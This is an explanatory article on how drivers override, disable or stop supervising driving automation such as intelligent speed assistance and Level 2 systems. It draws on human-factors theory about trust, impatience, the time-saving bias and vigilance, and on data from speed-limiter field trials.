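# Whether drivers keep automated driving systems switched on: override, disabling and supervision

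## The systems, and what it means to override, switch off or stop watching them

Driving automation systems do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Nearly all the systems sold for private cars leave a human driver in charge. The driver can override the system with a pedal, switch it off, or leave it on and stop paying attention to it, so any safety benefit depends partly on how the driver uses it. Researchers, carmakers and regulators have studied how often drivers do each of these things, how much of it comes from impatience with a car that feels slow, and how well people supervise a system that seldom needs intervention.

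### A week of commuting

Porsche sells cars with a function that keeps them to the speed limit. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent two such cars to Porsche employees for their drives to and from work. The function takes the legal limit from a map and confirms it with a camera that reads road signs. It also slows the car for bends and roundabouts and holds a gap behind any vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. The driver uses a lever to turn the function on and off and to change the chosen speed, and can override it with either pedal.

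Suppose a car slows for a roundabout more than the driver likes, and the driver presses the accelerator. This is an override, in which the driver's input takes precedence for a few seconds and the system then carries on. A few kilometres later, on an empty road with a low speed limit, the driver cancels the function with the lever and drives the rest of the trip by hand. This is a disengagement because a period of automated control has ended, and it would also be one if the system had ended that period itself. In both cases the driver has taken over, first for a few seconds and then for the rest of the trip.

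While driving by hand, the commuter goes over the speed limit, a separate speed warning starts to beep, and the commuter turns it off in a menu. This is disabling, which can last for one trip or permanently. On Tuesday the commuter never touches the lever. If the function would have helped on that trip, this is disuse, the hardest of these behaviours to observe because nothing happens that a recorder could log.

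The opposite fault is misuse, which means relying on a system more than it warrants. For example, the Porsche function does not respond to red lights, so a driver who expects it to stop at one is misusing it. The most common form of misuse in later sections is looking away from the road.

Sources use these words differently. Schwager and colleagues count "interventions", which include short takeovers and also changes to the chosen speed, such as raising it slightly above the limit, that leave the system in control throughout. (Some cars, including Teslas, let the driver set such a margin in advance.) *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's international rules for systems that steer and control speed together, defines an override much as above, as a temporary intervention through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. But it uses "driver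 disengagement" when the system's monitoring indicates that the driver is unable to follow the road and step in, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning. It also distinguishes a system that is off from one that is on and standing by, either ready to resume or waiting until conditions allow it, so a system that is not driving at a given moment may still be switched on.

The distinction between overriding and disabling a system matters most in practice, because only an overridden system will be working again by the next bend. EU law makes this distinction for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), the family of systems that includes the beeping warning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires manufacturers to report how much driving happens with ISA on or off and, separately, how much happens with the limit observed or overridden. The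 European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning body, asked that switching ISA off should take a sequence of actions, so that drivers would not confuse it with a momentary override.

None of these acts is a mistake in itself. Schwager and colleagues list three reasons for stepping in: the car is in a situation it was not built for, it has wrong information, or the driver would prefer something else. A driver may press the same pedal for any of these reasons, and it is often impossible to tell which one applied from vehicle data alone. The researchers therefore had drivers speak the reason for each intervention into a phone.

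### Who does what at each level

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sets out the six levels usually used to sort these systems. A chart for the public, also from SAE International (2021), arranges the levels by what the human in the driver's seat has to do.

| Level | Name | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
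|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives, and supervises the feature |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives, and supervises the feature |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives in set conditions | Takes over when the feature asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives in set conditions | Need not take over |
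| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives in all conditions | Need not take over |

The "set conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which its makers built it to work.

At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person is still the driver. The explainer *Driving Automation Definitions* states the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". It adds that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles. One car can have features at several levels, and the level can change within a trip. If a Level 2 system stops steering for a while but keeps controlling speed, UNECE treats it as Level 1 until the steering returns.

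### How the systems work

With adaptive cruise control (ACC), a Level 1 feature, the driver chooses a speed and a following gap. The car holds the speed on an open road and slows to keep the gap when its sensors (radar and a camera, in the Porsche) detect a slower vehicle ahead. It responds to very little else. Schwager and colleagues point out that ACC follows a leading vehicle but ignores other traffic at a give-way line, so the driver has to recognise the situation and brake. Their Porsche function adds the map and the speed limits to ACC but has the same limitation, and the driver has to restart it manually after a long standstill.

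Partial automation, or Level 2, adds continuous steering. UNECE's rules describe it as assistance that supports but never replaces the driver, who remains responsible throughout. The system works within limits declared by its maker but may not detect when it has reached one, so the rules require driver monitoring. The car checks for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, warns a driver who lapses, and stops if the driver does not respond. UNECE concedes that this monitoring detects only physical signs, so it cannot show whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it.

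Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes driving more comfortable but does not change the system's level. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, allows hands-free driving but requires drivers to keep their eyes on the road (TimesLIVE, *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028*, 2026). The industry calls the more capable systems "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", but these labels are not SAE levels. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that UN delegates have backed rules under which a car may overtake without asking the driver to confirm. The driver of such a car has to supervise its decisions as well as its control of speed and lane.

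At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must be able to take over on request. Within its domain, the system handles every situation that its makers could reasonably expect. The manufacturer also carries the liability from Level 3 upwards, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), which may be why the domains have been narrow. BMW's system worked at speeds up to 60 km/h, and BMWBlog's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that it did not function in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* describes a pilot car near Beijing in which a blue light comes on only along designated stretches of road. On those stretches, the driver may let go of the wheel and briefly look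 away, but may not shut their eyes for long, undo the seat belt or leave the seat. If the car detects any of these, it issues a takeover request.

ISA deals only with the speed limit, and many versions don't control the car. The mildest display the limit, and others also warn the driver when the car exceeds it. A limiter stops the accelerator from taking the car past the limit. Limiters are called overridable if the driver can override them and fixed if not.

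How much insisting is needed depends on the design. Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020), in *ISA Interface Study*, built five versions into a driving simulator at the University of Leeds:

- An audible warning played three high beeps every five seconds for as long as the driver stayed over the limit.
- A vibrating pedal buzzed like a mobile phone until the speed came down.
- A "haptic" pedal pushed back. Its resistance, normally about 20 newtons, climbed steeply just above the limit. It then dropped to 30 newtons once the car was 6% over, so a driver who had pushed through met little further opposition.
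- A limiter made the pedal go dead just short of the limit. To get past it the driver had to stamp, moving the pedal through at least 30% of its travel within a quarter of a second. The limiter then stayed out of the way until the car's speed was legal again.
- The last version combined this limiter with the vibration.

Pressing the accelerator hard to exceed the speed set by the limiter is an override in the strict sense, because the limiter resumes by itself. A warning beep doesn't hold the car back, so overriding it just means continuing to drive above the limit.

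In the European Union, vehicle makers choose between an acoustic warning, a vibrating warning, a pedal that pushes back and speed control for ISA, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The law that Carsten and colleagues quote rules out fixed limiters, because drivers must remain able to exceed the speed the system prompts. The law also lets drivers turn ISA off. Under the European Commission's regulation, they can shut down the whole system, or only the warning or speed control while the display stays on. Makers may also provide a button that silences a single warning. ISA may switch off automatically when an automated system takes control of the car's speed. A report that ISA was off during a trip could therefore refer to full, partial or automatic deactivation, but not to a single silenced warning.

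### Which systems start on

ISA in a new European car is on at every start, and a driver who doesn't want it has to switch it off. The other systems stay off until the driver turns them on. The driver pulls a lever or stalk to start ACC, and the engineer in the Beijing pilot car did the same to start Level 3. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists an amendment to the UN regulation on partial automation that clarifies that the system is off by default.

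This affects what counts as a failure to use a system. For ISA it means disabling the system, which leaves a trace, while for ACC and partial automation it mostly means not switching the system on. The drivers also differ, because ISA has been compulsory in all new EU cars since July 2024, whereas ACC and lane centring remain optional (FIA European Bureau, *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS*, 2026). Many people with ACC presumably wanted it, while many with ISA never asked for it. Differences in how often drivers use the two systems therefore partly reflect differences in who has them.

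### What a private buyer can have in late 2026

A buyer who wants more than ACC will in practice get partial automation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, had 1.74 million paying customers worldwide in the third quarter, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026), and began to reach cars in mainland China on 4 December. Ford, GM, Rivian, BMW and Mercedes also offer supervised systems. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July, according to an official cited in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Level 3 has almost disappeared from the market. BMW found too little demand to make a profit on its version, which cost €5,110, and now charges €1,450 for the supervised replacement. Mercedes paused the only Level 3 system on sale in the United States, which was limited to certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear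 daylight, at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. In Beijing, Arcfox cars with Level 3 run as a pilot fleet on set routes. Ford and GM plan Level 3 cars for 2028. Tesla aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Robotaxis raise none of the questions here because they have no driver at the controls to override or supervise the system.

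### Leaving a system on, and watching it

These systems rely on drivers to leave them on and, at Levels 1 and 2, to watch them while they are on. ISA depends almost entirely on being left on. ACC also needs watching, but the driver is still steering and so has a reason to look at the road. Partial automation needs just as much watching and gives the driver the least to do in the meantime. At Level 3, drivers no longer have to watch the system, but they must respond when the car signals them to take over.

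Drivers who supervise a system closely may be more likely to override it or switch it off. Schwager and colleagues argue that a driver who has to observe a system closely becomes fully aware of how it drives, notices every difference from their own driving, and steps in if the differences are large enough. UNECE warns that the better a system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less they will supervise it. If both are right, drivers will watch a clumsy system attentively and find plenty of reasons to switch it off, but will leave a smooth one on and stop paying attention. Measures aimed at one problem could then worsen the other. Strict monitoring might keep drivers' eyes on the road but make the car's driving style more irritating, and tuning the car to its owner's taste might remove the irritation but also make the owner less vigilant.

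So far this is only an argument, without measurements to support it. Schwager and colleagues make it before presenting their data, and their drivers had to explain each intervention aloud, which would probably make anyone notice more of a car's faults. UNECE gives its warning as a reason for a rule. The size of the conflict also depends on what a watchful driver notices. A commuter who brakes for a red light that the Porsche function cannot detect is supervising it as its makers intend, and has learned nothing that should discourage them from using it. A driver who speeds up through a roundabout because the car feels slow has not corrected an error, but may well question whether to use the function again.

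## Theories of why drivers switch automation off or stop watching it

Drivers take over from automation for different reasons. One commuter may brake for a red light because they doubt that the car can cope, while another may speed up through a roundabout because they want to get home sooner, even though they think the car is coping well. Psychologists have a well-developed explanation for the first kind of takeover but a much less developed one for the second. Drivers who leave the system on but stop watching it need a third explanation. Most of the theory about them is older than the cars and began with research on wartime radar operators and process plant control rooms.

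### Trust and self-confidence

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation in general: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off, and misuse and disuse are the two faults already described. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. On that definition, a carmaker could commit abuse by automating steering just because it was technically possible, leaving the driver only to watch.

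Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse of automation on false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. If a collision warning sounds in 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones, and one moment in a thousand is dangerous, then in 100,000 moments the driver will hear 99 justified warnings and 999 false ones. A driver who turns this warning off is right that most of its alarms are false, but loses a device that would have warned them of nearly every danger.

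For systems that control something, the usual explanation is trust. *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992) proposes that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in their own ability, and take manual control if their self-confidence is higher. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) applies the same rule to cars, and adds that a high workload may lead people to switch off even automation they trust.

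The rule has experimental support. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three controllers that they could leave on automatic or work by hand. A model accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers. It combined their ratings of trust and self-confidence with a term for individual bias, since some people leaned towards one mode whatever their ratings. A fault affected trust over several trials, so needless braking on one trip might keep a driver off a system for several more. Lee also found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. This supports half of the conflict between use and supervision, since it suggests that people watch most closely the machines they are most inclined to switch off.

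Suppose a driver has used automated speed control for a year and has never seen it misjudge a bend. They trust the system completely and rate their own driving no higher than the system's, so Lee and Moray's rule predicts that they will leave it on. But at a roundabout they press the accelerator because they find the car's slow speed tedious. If they then stop using the system, and the slower speed was safer, this is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but neither false alarms nor distrust can explain it.

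One could keep the rule by widening the meaning of trust. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists questions that an operator should ask about a system, including whether it is working and whether its actions will meet the operator's goals. Endsley also counts time constraints among the influences on trust. On this reading, the driver at the roundabout trusts the car to keep them safe but not to keep them on schedule. That seems a fair description, but it uses one word for two different problems. Better sensors would help with safety but not with the schedule. We also can't learn much about the schedule problem from Lee's experiments, because the operator of a pasteurisation plant presumably has the same goal that the controller is designed to meet.

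### Impatience

Any explanation of impatient drivers has to come from research on ordinary driving. The main factors are hurry, frustration, a liking for speed and mistaken beliefs about how much time driving faster saves.

Hurry is the best-studied reason. *Predicting Time Pressure of Powered Two-Wheeler Riders for Proactive Safety Interventions* (2026) summarises earlier literature, which reports that drivers under time pressure go faster, accept shorter gaps in traffic and run a higher risk of crashing. The evidence on crashes is mixed, however. *Time pressure and driving*, by Coeugnet, Naveteur and colleagues, found no more self-reported accidents among time-pressured drivers. It suggests that people who are always in a hurry may become more skilled, or that other drivers make allowances for them. A deadline produces time pressure only if the driver cares about meeting it.

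Cazes, Camps and Lemercier (2024), in *Effect of situational factors known to elicit anger*, asked 313 people to imagine riding in a highly automated car (Level 4 or 5) on the way to catch an urgent train. In different scenarios, the passenger had left late, the train was delayed, the car slowed down for fog, or another vehicle blocked the road. People were more willing to take over when conditions conflicted with the purpose of the trip. One group was generally willing to take over, another was generally unwilling, a third responded to other road users, and a fourth responded to the goal of the trip. The fog scenario is particularly relevant here because the car has a good reason to be slow, and a person taking over would be removing a safety margin. However, participants only reported what they thought they would do in an imagined situation.

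Frustration can build up before the driver gets into the car. *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment with 47 people in a simulated self-driving car. Some first spent ten minutes writing about a memory that made them angry, some met annoying events on the road, and some had both. The combination produced the highest ratings of anger. So drivers who are already angry may override the automation in situations they would otherwise tolerate. The paper also cites earlier work in which some drivers took control to prevent themselves from becoming angry, especially under time pressure. If that is right, drivers may override the automation to manage their mood as much as to arrive sooner.

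There is less evidence that angry people switch systems off. *Exploring driving anger caused impairment of takeover performance* reports that angry taxi drivers were more likely than calm ones to deactivate partial automation in one kind of scenario, and took over more aggressively, for example by refusing to give way. In other scenarios, where they had to take over, they were slower to do so. At least among professional drivers, anger therefore seems to make people more willing to take control by choice, but worse at taking over when they have to.

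Some people like driving fast whatever their mood. Roidl, Siebert and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing a multivariate model for predicting driving performance*, found in two studies that angrier participants drove faster and accelerated harder, but that highly motivated male drivers did so regardless of their emotional state. Among the 103 Tesla users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed, reasons for switching automation off included being in a hurry, frustration with the system, wanting to close a gap or match the surrounding traffic, and enjoying driving. Drivers who enjoy driving might switch the automation off even when it is driving at exactly the speed they would have chosen.

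Few driving studies measure impatience directly, which weakens this evidence. Most infer it from speeding or the intention to speed. *Impatience and time pressure* is an exception. In that study, 48 people watched eight films, shot from the driver's seat, each of which ended with the car having to stop in the road. The participants moved a cursor to show how their impatience rose or fell during the stop, and half of them had first done an exercise to make them feel short of time. Impatience was an agitated and unpleasant state that depended on how long people expected the stop to last and how much time pressure they felt, as well as on the delay itself. This might explain why a car that slows down for no visible reason is so irritating, since the driver can't tell when it will speed up again. However, the participants were watching films of a stationary car, and being held at a lower speed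 than one would like may not feel the same.

Speeding is not reliable evidence of impatience, because people speed for other reasons too. Jamson (2006), in *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, cites an older survey in which 26% of drivers in urban areas did not know the speed limit, and these drivers were going faster than the rest. A driver who doesn't know the limit may be patient and may welcome a system that displays it.

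### How much time a higher speed saves

The time that a driver saves by going faster is

time saved = d(1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where d is the distance, v₁ is the original speed and v₂ is the higher one. Ten miles at 60 mph take 10 minutes, and at 70 mph they take about 8 minutes 34 seconds, so the extra 10 mph saves about 86 seconds. The same ten miles take 30 minutes at 20 mph and 20 minutes at 30 mph, a saving of 10 minutes. The same increase in speed is worth seven times as much on the slow road.

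People underestimate the time saved by speeding up from a low speed and overestimate the time saved by speeding up from a high one, an error psychologists call the time-saving bias. In one of Ola Svenson's studies, people thought a road improvement that raised average speeds from 70 to 110 km/h would save more time than one that raised them from 30 to 40 km/h. Over 10 km, the first saves about three minutes and the second saves five.

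Svenson also found a formula that describes people's answers. When speed rises from v₁ to v₂ over a given distance d, the time saving they judge is proportional to (v₂ − v₁)/v₂. The correct saving is d(v₂ − v₁)/(v₁v₂), so people in effect forget to divide by the starting speed. Someone who followed Svenson's formula would think that going from 20 to 30 mph saved 2.3 times as much time as going from 60 to 70, when it actually saves seven times as much. Peer and Gamliel (2013), in *Pace yourself*, attribute the bias to a failure to see that the relation between speed and time is a curve.

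Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, but people might do better when driving, because they can feel the time passing. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, tested this in a driving simulator in Sweden. Twelve people drove a stretch of rural road at a set speed and then drove it again, trying to finish exactly three minutes sooner. They had a speedometer, but no clock or information about the distance.

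| Starting speed | Speed needed to save 3 minutes | Average speed driven | Time actually saved | Time drivers thought they had saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 36.4 km/h | 45.5 km/h | 6.1 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 100 km/h | 121.5 km/h | 113.5 km/h | 2.2 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

The drivers judged their average speeds accurately, so their mistake was about how much they would gain from the speed. Only twelve drivers took part, but their errors were large and in the directions that the questionnaire results predict.

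The bias affects overriding differently depending on whether the driver is asking how much time a higher speed would save or what speed would save a given amount of time. Suppose a system holds the car at 60 mph on a motorway, and the driver wonders whether to override it and do 70. The bias makes the 86 seconds saved seem like more, which favours overriding. On a street where the system holds the car at 20 mph, drivers underestimate the time they would save by going faster, so they should tolerate the delay better than the arithmetic warrants. But a driver who is already late and wants to make up three minutes will tend to choose too high a speed on the slow road and too low a speed on the fast one. Peer, in *The time-saving bias, speed choices and driving behavior*, found that drivers with a strong bias chose unduly high speeds more often than other drivers.

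So misjudged time savings can't fully explain impatience with slow cars, and in towns they may explain little of it. A driver who dislikes going 20 mph is right that it adds a lot of time per mile, but few people drive ten miles at that speed, so the total delay is small. Over a single mile, driving at 20 mph instead of 30 mph takes one minute longer. The difference is usually smaller in practice, because the speeds in the formula are averages and a car that goes faster between traffic lights still has to stop at them. None of these experiments involved an automated system, and I know of no measurement that connects a driver's bias with how often they override one.

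### When the riskiest drivers use a system least

If impatience and a liking for speed lead drivers to switch systems off, those drivers will tend to be the ones who most need them. Leonard Evans called this selective recruitment in his work on seat belts in the 1980s. According to Jamson, Evans used American crash statistics to show that the more severe a crash was, the less likely the driver was to have been wearing a belt. People who chose to wear belts were generally less likely to have severe crashes. Jamson's own trials of ISA found a similar pattern, since drivers who admitted that they enjoyed breaking the speed limit used the system less.

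An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system cuts a driver's crash risk by 30% while it is on. Four-fifths of drivers have a risk of 1, in arbitrary units, and use the system for 90% of their driving. The other fifth have a risk of 3 and use it for 40%.

| Group | Share of drivers | Risk per driver | Use | Contribution to total risk | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
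| Lower risk | 80% | 1 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.216 |
| Higher risk | 20% | 3 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.072 |
| All drivers | 100% | 1.4 on average | 80% on average | 1.40 | 0.288 |

The system cuts crashes by about 21% (0.288 divided by 1.40). An estimate based on average use would be 80% of 30%, or 24%, which is too high because the system is on for 80% of the driving but covers only 69% of the risk.

The example also shows that extra use would do the most good among higher-risk drivers. If the higher-risk fifth used the system as much as everyone else, average use would rise by 10 points and the cut in crashes would rise to 27%. If the lower-risk drivers instead went from 90% to 100%, average use would rise by 8 points, but the cut would rise only to just over 22%. A manufacturer that reported only average use could therefore show nearly the same improvement in both cases.

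The calculation assumes that the system protects everyone equally well while it is on. This is doubtful for a speed limiter, which does little for a driver who never speeds and a good deal for one who does, so the loss from selective recruitment would be larger than in the example. The calculation also treats each driver's risk as constant, but the same person may switch a system off on the days when they are late and driving badly. On the other hand, drivers who switch a system off where it works poorly lose less than the average benefit, which tends to make the loss smaller.

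### Why it is hard to watch a machine that works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge argues that an operator who only monitors has a very boring but very responsible job, with no chance to practise the skills that the responsibility requires. Taking manual control gives the operator some of that practice, so these operators need not have distrusted the machinery or been in a hurry. Some drivers may switch off partial automation for similar reasons.

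Bainbridge's main argument is that automating a task can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes noticing when something has gone wrong and taking over. But manual skills decay without use, and an operator who has not been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. In plants run by hand, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took charge. A driver who has to take over in a hurry has no time to do this. Takeovers also tend to happen in unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than average when they are likely to have less.

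Bainbridge also saw that automation can hide its own failures. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault makes everything look normal until it can't correct any further. In a car, for example, the system might keep steering against a worsening pull to one side. She also doubted that forcing operators to pay attention would work. The classic method was to make them log readings, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

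Bainbridge's claim that people cannot keep watching relied on work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for faint blips, and the longer they watched, the more they missed. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer moving round a clock-like dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments repeated the finding, and the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, so an ordinary commute is long enough for it to happen.

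Psychologists still disagree about what declines when people keep watch for a long time. They usually study this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a watcher can tell a signal from the background (sensitivity) from how sure they need to be before they respond (the criterion). If a car begins to drift towards the edge of its lane, a driver whose sensitivity has fallen doesn't notice, while one with a stricter criterion notices something but assumes that the car will correct it, as it always has before. Researchers can distinguish the two by counting false alarms as well as missed signals, because a person who becomes more reluctant to respond will also raise fewer false alarms. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes some experiments that found lower sensitivity and others that found a stricter criterion, and adds that watchers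 may also stop attending to the display for a while. A camera in the car can detect that a driver has looked away, but not that a driver has seen the drift and decided to wait.

The shift in criterion isn't obviously irrational. People learn how rare the signals are and adjust their expectations. A driver who has covered thousands of miles without a failure has good evidence that the next odd movement will also be harmless. Endsley makes a similar argument, which she calls the automation conundrum, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of research on how people oversee automated systems. She argues that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less likely they are to be able to take over when they need to.

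Her explanation centres on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In her account, people trust a reliable system and check it less, as UNECE warns. They also get less feedback than they would from doing the task, and they take in information less well when they are passive. As a result, they are slow to notice a problem and then slow to work out what to do about it.

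### How far these findings carry over to driving

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Mackworth's data do not support so strong a claim. A 10% fall in accuracy is serious if the signal is a submarine or a stationary lorry, but people still detect most of what they detected at the start. Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how well people were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. This suggests that a warning telling drivers to stay alert will achieve little unless it also interrupts them.

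A more basic objection is that watching a road differs from watching a clock face. A road changes constantly and offers many things to look at, and what happens on it matters to the person watching. Laboratory evidence gives this objection some support. In *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, the psychologist Jack Adams and his team had people watch complex displays with many sources of signals for two and a half to three hours at a stretch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that with between 6 and 36 sources the decline was small or absent, although people still missed a fair number of signals throughout. But another experimenter found that performance got worse sooner when people watched three displays instead of one. Complexity can evidently help or hurt, and there is no settled explanation of when it does each.

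I would put more weight on a difference in the opposite direction, which is that signals can be much rarer for a driver supervising automation than in the classic laboratory experiments. Those experiments used about 30 signals an hour, and people detect signals less well as they become rarer. In figures that Endsley collected for self-driving test cars in California, Waymo's cars went 5,596 miles between disengagements in 2017, or 140 hours at an average of 40 mph. The supervisor of even an old test system could therefore wait thousands of times longer than Mackworth's volunteers did. The road supplies plenty of other events, but a driver can follow them with interest without checking whether the car has responded. Bainbridge similarly noticed that manual operators spotted abnormal behaviour in the variables they were controlling but could be poor at spotting it in others. In simulator experiments,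 drivers have missed automation failures that came without an obvious cue.

One criticism of Bainbridge's tradition is that it dwells on human failings and takes human competence for granted. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors specialists treat human variability as something to eliminate or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. Drivers who brake early near a school or switch a system off in heavy rain are supplying judgement that its designers did not build in. This argument seems right, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because drivers can only adapt to something they have noticed.

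Endsley's conundrum leaves open whether a more reliable system is safer or more dangerous. That depends on how many failures the driver does not catch, which is the number of failures multiplied by the proportion missed. Suppose that one system fails ten times in 10,000 miles and its alert driver misses 10% of the failures, leaving one uncaught. A more reliable system fails once over the same distance, and its complacent driver misses 50%, leaving an average of 0.5 uncaught. The second driver supervises much less well but is safer. If the first driver had missed only 5% and the second had missed 60%, the more reliable system would have had more uncaught failures, 0.6 compared with 0.5.

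## Trials of cars that drive more slowly than their drivers would

Speed limiters are convenient for studying impatience because the driver still steers and brakes, and the limiter does little that could frighten anyone except make the car slower than surrounding traffic. Since the early 2000s, researchers and fleet managers have fitted intelligent speed assistance (ISA) to simulators, borrowed cars and city vehicles. Several of these trials recorded when drivers overrode it or switched it off.

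### Eighteen drivers with a free choice

Jamson ran two small experiments at the University of Leeds, one with ten drivers in a simulator and one with eight on real roads. Everyone first drove a set route without ISA, then repeated it with a limiter, three times in the simulator and twice on the road. The limiter was on at the start of each of these drives, and drivers could switch it off and on with buttons on the steering wheel. Jamson told them to use it as much or as little as they wished.

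Drivers kept the system on for about half of the time overall and about 60% of the time on real roads. Having it available reduced speeding in towns. The share of time drivers spent more than 10% over the limit fell from 41% to between 25% and 30% on the simulator's 30 mph streets, and from 18% to 13% on real 30 mph streets. Speeding hardly changed on the fastest roads, where there had been little to begin with.

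Most of the time that ISA was off, drivers were not speeding. On the road route, they had it off about 40% of the time but exceeded the limit only about 10% of the time. For the other 30%, the limiter would have made no difference because traffic and junctions were already keeping the car below the limit, and a driver in a queue has no reason to turn a limiter back on. The percentage of time that a limiter is on can therefore make drivers seem more hostile to it than they are.

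The exception was a rural stretch where the limit dropped from 60 mph to 30. Drivers used ISA only about 30% of the time there and sped as much as they had without it. They told Jamson that they felt pressured by traffic behind them and uncomfortable keeping to the limit, so they seem to have been responding to other drivers' impatience rather than their own. ISA use also fell by about 10% between the first road drive with the system and the second.

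Jamson's evidence that the drivers who most need ISA use it least, known as selective recruitment, is weak. In the simulator, how much people sped was unrelated to how much they used the limiter. On the road, faster drivers did use it less (a correlation of −0.43), but drivers' own reports of how often they sped were only weakly related to use (−0.20). Jamson marks the −0.43 correlation as statistically significant. With eight drivers, though, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the analysis may have treated repeated measurements of the same people as separate cases.

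### Six months with a limiter

A longer British trial recorded people's ordinary driving. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, analysed data from 79 people who each drove one of twenty Skoda Fabias fitted with a speed limiter for six months. The researchers left the limiter off for the first month, switched it on for the next four and switched it off again for the last. The cars covered 570,660 km, including 352,109 km in the four months with the limiter on. About half the drivers were private motorists who had answered newspaper advertisements in Leeds and Leicestershire, and the rest worked for local employers, mostly councils.

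When the car neared the speed limit, a computer compared how far the driver was pressing the accelerator with how far it needed to be pressed to hold the limit, and passed the smaller value to the engine. The system could also apply the brakes, and it made the accelerator vibrate if the driver pushed much too hard. Drivers could override the system by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter resumed when they pressed a green button or the car's speed fell below the limit.

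The table gives percentages of the distance driven on roads with each speed limit.

| Speed limit | Over the limit, month 1 (no ISA) | Over the limit, months 2–5 (ISA) | Over the limit, month 6 (no ISA) | ISA overridden, months 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
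| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

The reductions in speeding were statistically significant except on 20 mph and 60 mph roads. Only about half the drivers entered a 20 mph zone, and the 60 mph roads were mostly country roads where bends and traffic already kept speeds down.

A fall from 39.5% to 35% on 30 mph roads seems small for a device meant to stop speeding. Part of the reason is that the researchers had set the limiter loosely enough for the car to reach the limit uphill, which let it creep over the limit on the flat. Many drivers also stopped using the speedometer as their guide and drove at whatever speed the limiter allowed. The effect on high speeds was clearer. With ISA, the speed that 85% of driving was at or below fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph on 30 mph roads, and from 78.0 to 73.7 mph on 70 mph roads.

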